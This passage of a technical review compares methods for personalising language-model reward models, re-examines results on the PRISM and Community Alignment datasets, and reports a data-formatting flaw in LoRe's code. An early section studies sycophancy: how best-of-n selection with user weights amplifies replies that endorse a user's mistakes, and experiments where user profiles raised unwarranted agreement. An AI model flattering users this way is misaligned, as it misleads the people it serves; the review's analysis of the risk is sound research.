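where the covariance is over replies from the original model. As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring replies, so endorsement becomes more common if it is overrepresented among them. Shapira and colleagues have a reward for the whole population in mind, but the formula holds for any fixed reward, including one user's.

In the extreme case, a user's weights rank every reply that endorses her mistake above every reply that corrects it. If the original model endorses the mistake 20% of the time, best-of-4 sampling endorses it 59% of the time and best-of-40 almost always. If the original model endorses it 1% of the time, the figures are 4% and 33%.

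Barreto and colleagues argue that the language model is a safeguard, because best-of-n can only choose among replies the model writes. If the candidates are all factually correct, the user's weights mainly affect matters of taste such as style. This holds if the model never writes a bad reply. But if 1% of its replies are bad, the safeguard is much weaker with 40 candidates than with four, because the larger set is more likely to include a bad one.

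It is unclear how many users would have such weights. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These figures are averages over people, so in Community Alignment the preferences of raters who like agreement and raters who dislike it could average out. That dataset has rater labels, so a developer could check by fitting a weight on agreement for each rater.

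Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalisation directly, using profiles in the prompt instead of learned weights. They gave 14 language models messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different person made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment shows that personal information can increase unwarranted agreement, but it doesn't measure the risk from a linear reward, because the users were synthetic and a profile can reveal a person's opinions, which a weight on brevity doesn't.

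In another experiment, more relevant to developers who name their features, they asked Claude to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validate the user's views and marked down replies that challenge them. Training a small Llama model to score well on 20 such values produced, on average, 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training it on their opposites. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, a user who gives a high weight to "supportive" replies may get agreement she didn't ask for.

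### Features that users shouldn't reweight

Signed weights let a model represent a user who dislikes formality, but they also allow a negative weight on accuracy or safety. This can happen even when the user doesn't want errors. If the accurate replies she saw were usually the long ones, and the features don't capture length separately, the model will learn her preference for short replies as a negative weight on accuracy, and best-of-n selection will then favour inaccurate replies.

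Non-negative weights, as in LoRe, only partly solve the problem. A user's weight on accuracy can still be zero, and since LoRe's learned features can take either sign, one of them might reward inaccuracy. Because the weights must sum to one, a higher weight on style also lowers the total weight on everything else.

Barreto and colleagues note that it should be easy to add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. Adding them isn't enough if each user's choices then set their weights. A developer could instead use the reward

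r_u = w_u·φ + v·s,

where s holds the protected features and everyone has the same weights v. When fitting w_u, the developer treats v·Δs as a known constant in each comparison.

A strong personal preference can outweigh a fixed weight. Suppose accuracy has a fixed weight of 3 and Ana's weight on brevity is 2. A reply that is two units briefer but one unit less accurate than another gains 4 and loses 3, so it scores higher. A fixed weight also gives less protection for people who choose consistently, because their estimated weights are larger. A minimum standard avoids both problems. The assistant discards every candidate that falls below a threshold on accuracy or safety, then uses the personal weights to choose among the rest. If no candidate passes, it has to generate more or decline to answer.

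Either approach needs a reliable measure of the protected quality, which is hard to define for flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that the boundary between sycophancy and personalisation is unclear. Agreeing with a user's taste in music is harmless, as is agreeing with her when she is right. A developer could split agreement into two features, agreement with correct claims and agreement with incorrect ones, and let users set the weight only on the first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader to make this kind of distinction, and it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples, so such a feature looks feasible for many claims. It is less clear what the feature should measure when a claim concerns a moral or political question on which informed people disagree.

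Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact correction, which subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. They show that this produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all those that keep flattery from rising above the original model's level. With personal rewards, the developer would have to calculate the penalty separately for each user, since a larger weight on agreement would take a larger penalty to cancel.

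## Whether user weights predict real people's choices

Personal weights are worth estimating only if they predict a real person's next choice better than weights shared by everyone. Most of the large gains so far came from artificial users. Most of the evidence about real people comes from two public datasets with rater labels.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023 to hold six conversations each with language models, two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. Developers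 turn the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated reply as the chosen one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose one of four replies. Some prompts were shared by many annotators, and the annotators wrote the rest.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
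| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Where the replies came from | 21 models, each answering independently | Mostly one model, asked for several different replies at once |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | 2,582 |

Eldagla and colleagues describe Community Alignment as a study of 15,000 participants, but that number belongs to a separate survey in the same paper.

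People can reveal a taste only if the replies differ in the relevant way, so the source of the replies matters. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies independently from one model, on average 15% of the sets contained a reply that expressed traditional values, compared with 60% when they asked for four replies with diverse values in a single request. They also relabelled PRISM's replies as if every rater consistently preferred one kind of value, such as traditional over secular, and fine-tuned language models on the result. The tuned models beat the originals on that value little more often than chance. When the models were tuned on varied replies to the same prompts instead, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

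A person's strong and steady taste of this kind could therefore be hard to detect in PRISM. So could a taste for longer or shorter replies, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer. Failing to find personal weights in PRISM is weaker evidence that people agree than failing to find them in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues designed to bring out differences.

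### Removing the personal weights made no difference

Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model, with its population part w̄ and personal deviations δ_u, to both datasets. The frozen embedding comes from Skywork, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. From Community Alignment, they kept only the English comparisons and sampled 200 people from those with at least 50 usable pairs. The median person supplied 225 pairs, or about 75 choices if each choice among four replies counts as three pairs, one for each rejected reply.

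After fitting the model, they set every δ_u to zero and predicted the held-out choices again. Accuracy changed by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, pooled over five random seeds and values of K from 1 to 20. On a test set of 9,010 pairs, that is about six predictions. The model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than Skywork's original reward, and the whole gain came from the population direction.

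A heavy penalty on the deviations could have caused this result by keeping them close to zero, and tuning had selected a penalty of 10, the largest value on the grid. Eldagla and colleagues therefore refitted the model with nine penalties between 0 and 16. The deviations made no measurable difference at any of them, and with no penalty their contribution was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250. It is a little odd that unpenalised deviations did no harm, since they should fit some noise. Training stopped when performance on the validation data levelled off, which may have kept the deviations small even without a penalty.

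The second test concerned new users. Eldagla and colleagues learned the features and the population direction from 140 people, froze both, and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from the new user | Population direction | Adapted weights | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
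| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the population direction, which predicted new users' choices about as well as those of the people it was learned from. But 50 pairs may represent only about 17 choices among four replies, fewer than the 30 answers that gave most of the benefit with Barreto and colleagues' artificial users. The penalty may also have limited adaptation. In the published objective, it applies to the average loss per comparison rather than the total, so its relative influence doesn't shrink as a user gives more answers, whereas an ordinary prior's would.

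The figure of −0.0007 comes from Community Alignment alone. For PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues instead compare how well a person's own fitted reward and that of a randomly chosen other person predict the person's choices. In both datasets, the person's own reward did about as well as the other person's. PRISM has much less data per user, with a median of only 15 pairs in the test set and about as many for fitting.

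The population direction is stable within Community Alignment. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a direction to each, one half's direction predicted the other half's choices only 0.2 percentage points less accurately than the other half's own direction did. The population direction doesn't carry over well between datasets. The one learned from PRISM predicted 60% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 64% for Skywork's original reward. Each direction comes from a particular group of raters judging particular kinds of replies, so a developer can't assume that it will suit the users of another product.

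### How strong a personal taste the test could detect

A null result means little if the method can't detect personal tastes. For the artificial users described earlier, a user's own fitted reward predicted their choices with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than another user's reward did, so the method can find strong and opposed preferences. But those users all judged text that a language model had written to vary in the qualities they cared about.

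Eldagla and colleagues ran a closer check by adding an artificial preference to PRISM's real replies. With 15 pairs per user, individual fits recovered the two opposed groups, whether the added preference followed a random direction or one representing "confidence" or "fluency". Without the artificial preference, personal rewards predicted 54% of choices and a single shared reward predicted 57%, so fitting individuals on so few real choices slightly reduced accuracy.

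The added signal was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two strengths reported, it was half the median length of a real embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length, so the signal was about 32 times as large as the component a real difference would typically have along a random direction. The experiment shows that 15 pairs per user are enough to find a sharp division into two groups, but Eldagla and colleagues accept that it could have missed weaker preferences or preferences encoded in another way.

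Sampling error could also hide small gains, and the spread over seeds doesn't fully measure it. If the full model and the population-only model disagree on 5% of the 9,010 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.05/9,010), or about 0.24 percentage points. It would be larger if several pairs came from the same choice. A true gain of a few tenths of a point would therefore be hard to tell from zero, but a gain of two or three points should have been obvious.

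All these tests also rely on one embedding, from a network trained to give a single reward for everyone. Such training does not encourage the network to preserve qualities on which people's preferences cancel out. This may explain why refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model brought no improvement for Barreto and colleagues' artificial users. Eldagla and colleagues learn their features from labelled raters, but only as linear combinations of what the frozen embedding already contains. Repeating the test while training the whole network would show whether that restriction matters.

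### LoRe's reported gains and the formatting flaw

Bose and colleagues had reported a far larger benefit in April 2025. They tested LoRe on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts, where 40 paid workers had each compared thousands of pairs of summaries. These are the published accuracies, with 150 training comparisons per known worker in the Reddit test:

| | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users | Reddit, known workers | Reddit, new workers |
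|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's original reward | 58.8% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Single reward fitted to the data | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

On PRISM, LoRe gained ten points for new users from fewer than four comparisons each. This seems surprising, since the 2026 adaptation methods gained only 0.7 and 1.4 points over their own single-reward baselines on the same dataset.

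Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code and found a flaw in how it prepares the data. The code stores the chosen reply as plain text but the rejected replies as a list, and the list's brackets, quotation marks and commas remain in the input to the network. A model can then identify the rejected reply from its punctuation without learning anything about preferences. Testing on new pairs doesn't expose the problem because the held-out comparisons have the same punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than Skywork's original reward.

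They also corrected a second error. LoRe can pull its features towards the direction Skywork uses to compute its reward, but the released code loaded a column from an internal layer instead. In their comparison on Community Alignment, which uses the corrected code, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. Its held-out accuracy was about three points below that of Skywork's original reward.

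It isn't clear how much of the published 71% the formatting flaw explains, since the flawed code gives about 98%. The punctuation should also have let a single reward pick out the rejected replies, yet Bose and colleagues reported only 61% to 64% for theirs. The code behind the published table may therefore have differed from the released version. According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the flaw had affected the accuracies reported for LoRe. Until somebody publishes corrected figures for the original experiment, the PRISM result shouldn't count as evidence for personal weights.

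The Reddit result may still stand, since Eldagla and colleagues didn't retest it. Its data is plentiful, averaging about 4,000 labelled pairs per worker, half of them for testing. For new workers, LoRe led the single reward by 6.2 points with 100 training comparisons per known worker, and by 2.4 points with 150. The lead shrank because the single reward improved from 60.0% to 64.3%, while LoRe barely changed. LoRe's lead at 100 comparisons was therefore probably due in part to the single reward being badly fitted, because it had 4,096 weights to learn from 2,000 comparisons. Giving every worker LoRe's average weights would have separated this effect from personal taste. Even if the remaining lead is real, it comes from 20 new workers who each supplied 50 comparisons.

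### A taste that does vary: lists or paragraphs

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for particular tastes in Community Alignment rather than fitting all the weights at once. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding difference as a combination of a few features, here about four of 32. A language model then described each feature, and they kept each one whose description correctly predicted its values on new pairs. The features seem to correspond to reasons people would give. Annotators' written explanations for their choices matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

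Annotators differed most in the weight they gave to paragraphs as opposed to bulleted lists. This weight had an estimated standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, after allowing for chance variation in the individual estimates. The next most variable feature had a standard deviation of 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

They then personalised that single weight, the one on paragraphs. They learned population weights from the half of the annotators who had contributed least. For each of the others, they started from the population value and adjusted the paragraph weight using between one and 16 of that person's conversations. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives the first reply a higher chance of winning in a randomly drawn pair where it won than in one where it lost. Personalisation raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a statistically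 significant gain. When only a few conversations were available, picking those whose replies differed most in format helped, as the theory of choosing questions predicts.

This linear latent-preference model has one personal weight, and it showed a benefit on the same dataset where Eldagla and colleagues found none. The two results can be reconciled, partly because AUC responds to changes in predicted probabilities, while accuracy changes only when the predicted winner does. For example, raising confidence in the right reply from 60% to 75% can improve AUC without improving accuracy. Movva and colleagues also estimated only one weight per person, for a feature they already knew to be divisive, so their estimates were less noisy. The two studies used different embeddings and selected comparisons differently, too.

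Accounting for differences in taste may improve accuracy only slightly, even when the differences are real. If the weights on paragraphs follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, a standard deviation of 0.42 with 18% of people above zero implies an average of about −0.38. For pairs of replies that differ only in this feature, by one standard deviation, always predicting the reply with more lists would be right about 59% of the time. Knowing every annotator's weight exactly would raise that to about 61%. The gain is small because most annotators prefer lists, and most of those who prefer paragraphs do so weakly. Real pairs also differ in other ways, or don't differ in format at all, so the overall gain would be even smaller. However, the assistant's replies could improve noticeably for annotators who strongly prefer paragraphs, even if the average gain is small.

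One weakness of the test is that the population weights came from low-volume annotators, while the people tested were high-volume annotators. If high-volume annotators share a view about lists, adjusting each person's weight could have only moved it towards their group's average. Predicting each person's choices with another high-volume annotator's weight would have shown whether this happened. The estimated variation between annotators makes it unlikely that a shared view explains the whole gain, but it may explain part of it.

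Movva and colleagues also found that some preferences reverse between datasets. Raters on LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. In Community Alignment, replies that stressed environmental sustainability often lost, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the prompts. A negative weight on sustainability would poorly predict what the same annotators want when they ask about the environment.

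### Reward models as stand-ins for people

Barreto and colleagues got a more favourable result when they used public reward models as raters, but they had removed examples with little disagreement, which made the task unusually suited to personalisation. With eight models, every remaining example split them five to three or four to four, so a method that makes the same prediction for every model could match at most 62.5% of choices. With ten models, the limit was 70%. A method that predicts each model separately has no such limit. On a dataset with natural levels of agreement, a single reward would be at much less of a disadvantage.

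Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their method would have a greater advantage if the reward models were replaced with the real users behind them, because averaging over many people smooths out their differences. That is plausible, but real users would add both disagreement that the weights can capture and noise that they can't. The results on PRISM and Community Alignment suggest that the noise may matter more, at least for features built on a frozen embedding. In a test of PReF, 28 volunteers preferred its personalised replies 67% of the time, but this doesn't settle the question because they didn't see replies chosen with another person's weights.

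### How consistently people choose

Measured disagreement between people often includes inconsistency within each person. Kirk and colleagues found that the model most often rated highest by PRISM's US participants had only a 45% chance of winning when it appeared with three others, and concluded that no single model would satisfy everyone. That figure may also reflect variation within each person, because someone may prefer one model's answer about religion and another's about recipes, or may rate two similar replies differently on another day. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the rating slider adds noise to each person's ratings. They also found only weak correlations between what participants said in advance they valued and the reasons they later gave for their ratings.

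The survey by Zhang and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. They scored each of the 15,000 respondents from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as traditional versus secular values, by averaging the scores of the replies that person picked. The scores clustered around the middle, with many people clearly to one side or the other. Each person saw about seven prompts per dimension. With that few, people choosing at random among the three hand-picked replies would have scores averaging 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so part of the spread would appear even if nobody had lasting values.

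The way to separate the two is to ask the same person about the same pair more than once. Neither dataset's procedure, as its authors outline it, includes such repeats. They would also show how accurate any model could be. Suppose a person gives the same answer on a share A of repeated pairs, and the two answers are independent. Even a model that knew the exact probability of every choice could then predict no more than

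(1 + √(2A − 1))/2

of that person's choices. It could predict at least a share A. The upper figure applies if all pairs are equally hard, and the lower one if some answers are certain and the rest are coin flips.

How to interpret the population direction's 67% accuracy in Community Alignment depends on how often people repeat their own choices. If they repeat 60% of them, the best possible accuracy is at most 72%, so personal weights could add at most 5 points, and better features or more data per user would hardly help. If they repeat 85%, the best possible accuracy is between 85% and 92%, so the model misses at least 18 points of predictable behaviour. The null result would then suggest that the embedding or the linear model had failed.

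In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data already show how often two people disagree. The formula of Saravanan and colleagues compares that rate with how often one person disagrees with themselves. Researchers could measure this second rate by showing some of those annotators the same replies again, after long enough for them to forget their first answers. Comparing the two rates would then show how much lasting disagreement there is for user weights to capture.

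## Preferences a linear model misses, and the alternatives

A linear latent-preference model predicts the same choice probability for any two pairs of replies with the same feature difference Δφ. If a user reliably answers two such pairs differently, no set of weights can fit both choices, and the developer has to change the features or the model.

### Four kinds of preference that fixed weights can't express

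Eva wants moderately formal replies. Her reward is −(f − 1)², where f is the formality of the reply. She therefore picks a reply at level 1 over one at level 0 with probability 0.73, but a reply at level 2 over one at level 1 with probability 0.27. The first reply is one unit more formal in both pairs, so a linear model whose only feature is f must assign both pairs the same probability. Adding f² as a feature fixes this, as L² did for length, and Eva's weights on (f, f²) are then (2, −1).

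Farid enjoys jokes only in correct answers. His reward is 3a + 2ah, where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h measures humour. He picks the answer that is one unit funnier 88% of the time when both are correct, and half the time when both are wrong. The feature difference on accuracy and humour is (0, 1) in both cases, and only the product ah distinguishes them.

If everybody shares Farid's condition, the developer can replace humour with "humour in correct answers" and keep the same number of weights. The model needs more weights if the condition varies between people. Suppose replies vary in accuracy, and each user welcomes jokes only above a personal accuracy threshold. No finite list of features reproduces every possible threshold exactly. A developer could divide accuracy into five bands and give each user a separate humour weight for each band, but this turns one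 weight into five and is still an approximation.

Grace wants formal emails and casual answers about history. Prompt-dependent features can represent this only if the prompt reveals the task. If she asks for a summary without indicating whether it is for her manager or herself, the features are the same in both cases and the model can only predict her average choice. Using separate weights for every task also leaves fewer of her choices for estimating each set. The developer can limit this problem by penalising differences between each task's weights and her overall weights, so that the estimates for a task with few recorded choices rely mostly on her choices in other tasks.

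Changes in a user's preferences are harder to capture by adding features, because the same pair of replies has the same Δφ a year later. A developer could add each feature multiplied by the date, which lets every weight change linearly over time. But if Grace's weight on formality rose from −1 to 0 over six months, the model would predict a weight of 1 after another six, even if her tastes had stopped changing.

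The usual alternative is to discount old answers. Suppose each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a thirtieth. In the long run, the answers together weigh as much as 30 undiscounted ones. Barreto and colleagues got most of the benefit from roughly that many answers with their artificial users. If a user's tastes change overnight, her old answers still make up 36% of the total weight after 30 new ones, and it takes 68 new ones to reduce that share to 10%.

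For a model that starts with eight features, the repairs have these costs:

| Preference | Features to add | Weights per user |
|---|---|---|
| A best middle level on any criterion | The square of each feature | 16 |
| Any criterion can depend on any other | The product of each pair of features | 36 |
| Different weights for each of five tasks | A copy of each feature for each task | 40 |
| Steady change over time | Each feature multiplied by the date | 16 |

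Each extra weight requires more answers from the user, so adding every square and product in case somebody needs them would defeat the purpose of a small K. Joint fitting in principle needs fewer features, because a neural network can compute a square or a product itself and tends to do so when this helps to explain the raters' choices.

### Ideal points

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a different model, in which each person has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Eva's ideal point on formality is 1. As Massimino and Davenport explain, too much of a feature can then be as bad as too little, whereas a weighted sum always favours more of a feature or always favours less.

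Let p_u be user u's ideal point, and let her reward be minus the squared distance between it and the reply's features. Expanding the square gives

r_u = −‖φ − p_u‖² = 2p_u·φ − ‖φ‖² − ‖p_u‖².

The last term is the same for every reply, so it cancels when she compares two:

reward difference = 2p_u·Δφ − Δ‖φ‖²,

where Δ‖φ‖² is the squared length of the first reply's features minus that of the second's. This is a linear latent-preference model with K + 1 features. The additional feature is ‖φ‖², and everyone has the same weight on it, −1.

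Suppose a user's ideal point is (1, 0) on brevity and formality, and she compares replies at (1, 0.5) and (2, 0). The squared distances are 0.25 and 1, so the first reply has a reward advantage of 0.75. The linear formula gives the same result. Since 2p_u·Δφ = −2 and Δ‖φ‖² = 1.25 − 4 = −2.75, the difference 2p_u·Δφ − Δ‖φ‖² is −2 + 2.75 = 0.75. The model predicts that she picks the first reply 68% of the time.

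Massimino and Davenport state that a traditional low-rank model can't reproduce such preferences unless all the items lie on a sphere. On a sphere, ‖φ‖² is the same for every reply, so it cancels and leaves ordinary weights of 2p_u. Their claim holds only if the model has to use the original K features, because a model that learns its own features needs just one more to reproduce these preferences.

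An ideal-point model is therefore a restricted linear model. Because of the restriction, the developer still estimates only K numbers for a new user, treating −Δ‖φ‖² as a known constant in the logistic regression. The fitting problem also stays convex. Adding a separately weighted square for each of the same eight features would double the number of weights.

However, if everyone has the same weight on ‖φ‖² and the same level of noise, everyone in the model is equally fussy about departures from their ideal. The restricted model also can't describe someone who prefers both extremes to the middle. Barreto and colleagues discuss earlier work by Dumoulin and colleagues on a rater who likes short texts and long texts but not middling ones. A linear model with length and squared length as features can represent that rater by putting a positive weight on squared length.

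This result depends on the distance being squared. If reward fell in proportion to the unsquared distance from the ideal point, the reward function would have a sharp peak in a different place for each user, and no finite list of features could reproduce all the peaks.

### When criteria interact

An ordinary ideal point has a fixed best level for each feature. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shopper who prefers one material for $50 shoes but might prefer another for $200 shoes. To allow for this, they replace the squared distance with (φ − p)ᵀM(φ − p), where the matrix M determines how much each feature matters and how features interact.

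For an assistant, let L be the length of a reply in hundreds of words and T its technical level, and suppose a user's penalty is

(L − 2)² − (L − 2)T + T².

For a reply with T = 0, her best length is 200 words. For one with T = 2, it is 300, because she accepts more words when the subject needs more explanation. In general, her best length is 2 + T/2, in hundreds of words.

Expanding this distance also gives a linear model. The weights on the squares and products of the features depend only on M, and the weights on the original features are 2Mp_u. With K features, M has K(K + 1)/2 parameters. If each user has her own M, an eight-feature model has 36 parameters for M and eight for the ideal point, or 44 per user.

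In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) reduce this burden by assuming that all users share M and differ only in their ideal points. They prove that N users must then supply an average of at least K + K(K + 1)/(2N) measurements each. With eight features and 100 users, that is 8.4 measurements each instead of 44. This minimum assumes that each measurement reveals the exact difference between two squared distances, so ordinary choices would require more. Determining an eight-feature model also requires at least 45 different items.

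Sharing M between users reduces the number of weights needed to model interactions, but it assumes that interactions work the same way for everybody. If one user wants technical replies to be longer and another wants them shorter, no shared M fits both. The same trade-off applies to Farid's jokes, where a condition needs extra weights unless everyone accepts it.

### PAL is close to a linear model

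PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies ideal points to language models. According to Barreto and colleagues, both of its versions compute each user's ideal point as a weighted average of a few learned prototypes. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one.

One version scores a reply by its distance from the ideal point. Write p_u = Σ_j a_j p_j, where p_j are the prototypes and a_j the user's weights on them. If the distance is squared, then

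−‖φ − p_u‖² = Σ_j a_j(−‖φ − p_j‖²) + a constant for the user.

The constant cancels in comparisons, leaving a weighted average of shared rewards, each of which measures closeness to one prototype. LoRe has the same form and the same constraint on the weights.

The other version makes the prototypes depend on the prompt and scores a reply by the cosine similarity between its features and the ideal point. The cosine formula divides by the length of the ideal point, which is the same for both replies. This division changes how confident the prediction is but not which reply wins, so a linear model with suitable features would predict the same winners.

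Because of this constraint, PAL can't represent a user whose ideal point lies outside the region that the prototypes enclose, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could learn more widely spaced prototypes, but the raters' choices may give little reason to place them beyond the raters' own tastes.

### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, departs further from the linear model. It works in three steps:

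1. An encoder network reads the user's past comparisons, including which reply she chose, and produces a probability distribution over a latent vector h.
2. A reward network takes the prompt, a reply and h, and computes the reward r(x,y,h). It can combine them in any way it has learned.
3. The difference between two such rewards goes into the logistic function to give the probability of each choice.

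Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log σ(r(x,y,h) − r(x,y′,h))] − KL(q(h), prior),

where y is the chosen reply, q is the encoder's distribution and the expectation is over h drawn from it. KL measures how far q is from a standard distribution, usually a normal one. This term discourages the encoder from using h to memorise individual users.

Because the reward can be nonlinear in h, one entry of h could represent a user's accuracy threshold for jokes, or the level of formality at which her reward peaks. The linear model may need many weights to represent either.

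For users who don't differ much from the average, the two approaches are nearly equivalent. If h̄ is the average latent vector, a smooth reward function satisfies

r(x,y,h) ≈ r(x,y,h̄) + (h − h̄)·∂r/∂h,

with the derivative taken at h̄. This is a shared reward plus a weighted sum of features, where the features are the entries of ∂r/∂h and the user's weights are h − h̄. VPL can gain from nonlinearity only when users differ enough for this approximation to fail.

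VPL is more flexible, but it relies on what its encoder has learned to extract from a new user's answers, whereas fitting linear weights uses every answer. With VPL, the developer also can't take the shortcut of multiplying a user's weights by a language model's average features, and has to score the replies again for each user.

### Letting a language model read past choices

In-context personalisation puts a user's past choices into a language model's prompt, and the model predicts her next choice or writes a reply to suit her. It needs no list of features and no separate fitting step. It could also use information that takes many comparisons to convey, such as a user's statement that she likes jokes except in messages about work.

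Group preference optimisation, by Zhao and colleagues, trains a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to predict some of a group's choices from others. A related method by Li and colleagues learns a vector for each user and supplies it to the language model along with the prompt. New users get a generic vector, and the method can add a second vector computed from written information about them.

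Barreto and colleagues describe both methods but tested a simpler one, in which ready-made language models read ten of a user's choices without having been trained on other people's choices. Their result is weak evidence about models that have learned from raters how to interpret such choices.

### PReF against VPL and PAL

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three methods on their 84 artificial users:

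| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% ± 1.8 | 78% ± 1.8 | 56% ± 2.2 |
| 10 | 83% ± 1.6 | 80% ± 1.7 | 59% ± 2.1 |
| 20 | 85% ± 1.6 | 80% ± 1.7 | 61% ± 2.1 |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure, because the paper's text describes them as AUC for choices between unseen replies, while the caption describes them as win rates against the original model's replies. On either measure 50% means no benefit, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell how large the gaps between them are in practice.

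VPL does not improve after ten answers, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to in-context learning's difficulty with many examples. PReF can also choose informative questions, so if VPL received random ones, part of PReF's lead came from better questions rather than from its linear reward.

Ideal points are unlikely to explain PAL's low scores, since its distance-based version can be almost the same model as LoRe. Shenfeld and colleagues gave PAL eight prototypes, which allow users to differ along seven dimensions, and the data contain seven pairs of opposite traits. A model of this form should have been able to do much better, so the problem may be in training. The researchers put equal effort into tuning each method by trying eight settings, but that doesn't guarantee that each reached its best performance.

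A separate reward model for each user isn't restricted to shared features, so it can represent any of the preferences above. On the same artificial data, it needed more than 500 comparisons per user to reach full performance. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that PReF needed about 1/25 as much data for the same result.

### Reward-feature models against networks and language models

Barreto and colleagues tested several alternatives on 500 new artificial users, with these results:

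| Method | Accuracy with 10 answers | Accuracy with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, no adaptation | 62.6% | – |
| Single reward with its last layer refitted | 62.9% | – |
| Network with three hidden layers | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| Network with five hidden layers | 52.4% | 56.2% |
| Reward-feature model, 32 features | 70.5% | – |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 50% | – |

The name "non-linear baselines" is misleading for the networks with hidden layers. Their design comes from Park, Liu and colleagues, whose reward is the inner product of a shared representation and a list of weights for each user. The reward is therefore linear in the user's weights, as in the reward-feature model. The hidden layers only make the features nonlinear in the text.

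The methods learned their features differently. The reward-feature model learned them from 60 raters and froze them before adaptation. The other networks kept only the underlying language model frozen, and learned their hidden layers together with the weights of all 500 new users. Each user gave ten answers, so there were only 5,000 comparisons for learning both. Barreto and colleagues suspected that this was too few, but raising the total to 50,000 helped only a little. They say they didn't search extensively for the best settings, so poor training could also explain the low scores. Either way, the result isn't evidence against models that are nonlinear in the user's weights.

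On four artificial raters that had supplied the training data, the reward-feature model scored 61.61% using two to eight answers for adaptation, and VPL's published accuracy was 61.49%. VPL drew a fresh set of past choices for every prediction, while the reward-feature model used the same set for many, so the 0.12-point gap is effectively a tie.

The language models had a much harder task than the reward-feature model. Each saw ten of a user's choices and then a new pair, while the reward-feature model also had features learned from raters in the same population. The users also had arbitrary likes and dislikes, such as the share of vowels in a reply, its punctuation and its alliteration.

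The instructions made matters worse by telling each language model to act as an impartial judge of quality and be as objective as possible. They presented the past choices as examples to help it understand the task, but didn't explain that all the choices came from one person whose tastes it should predict. Following these instructions closely could have led a model to ignore personal quirks.

Barreto and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the models relied on their own judgement of quality, which was unrelated to the artificial tastes. To check, they created a user who always prefers the more helpful reply, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without any examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. If this check used the same 985 test pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so the examples made no detectable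 difference to Gemini's accuracy. But a model that judges by quality can already roughly predict this user's choices, so the examples had little to add.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The test should not guide a choice between linear weights and in-context personalisation today. A useful repeat would give a current model clear instructions and show it other people's choices as well as the user's.

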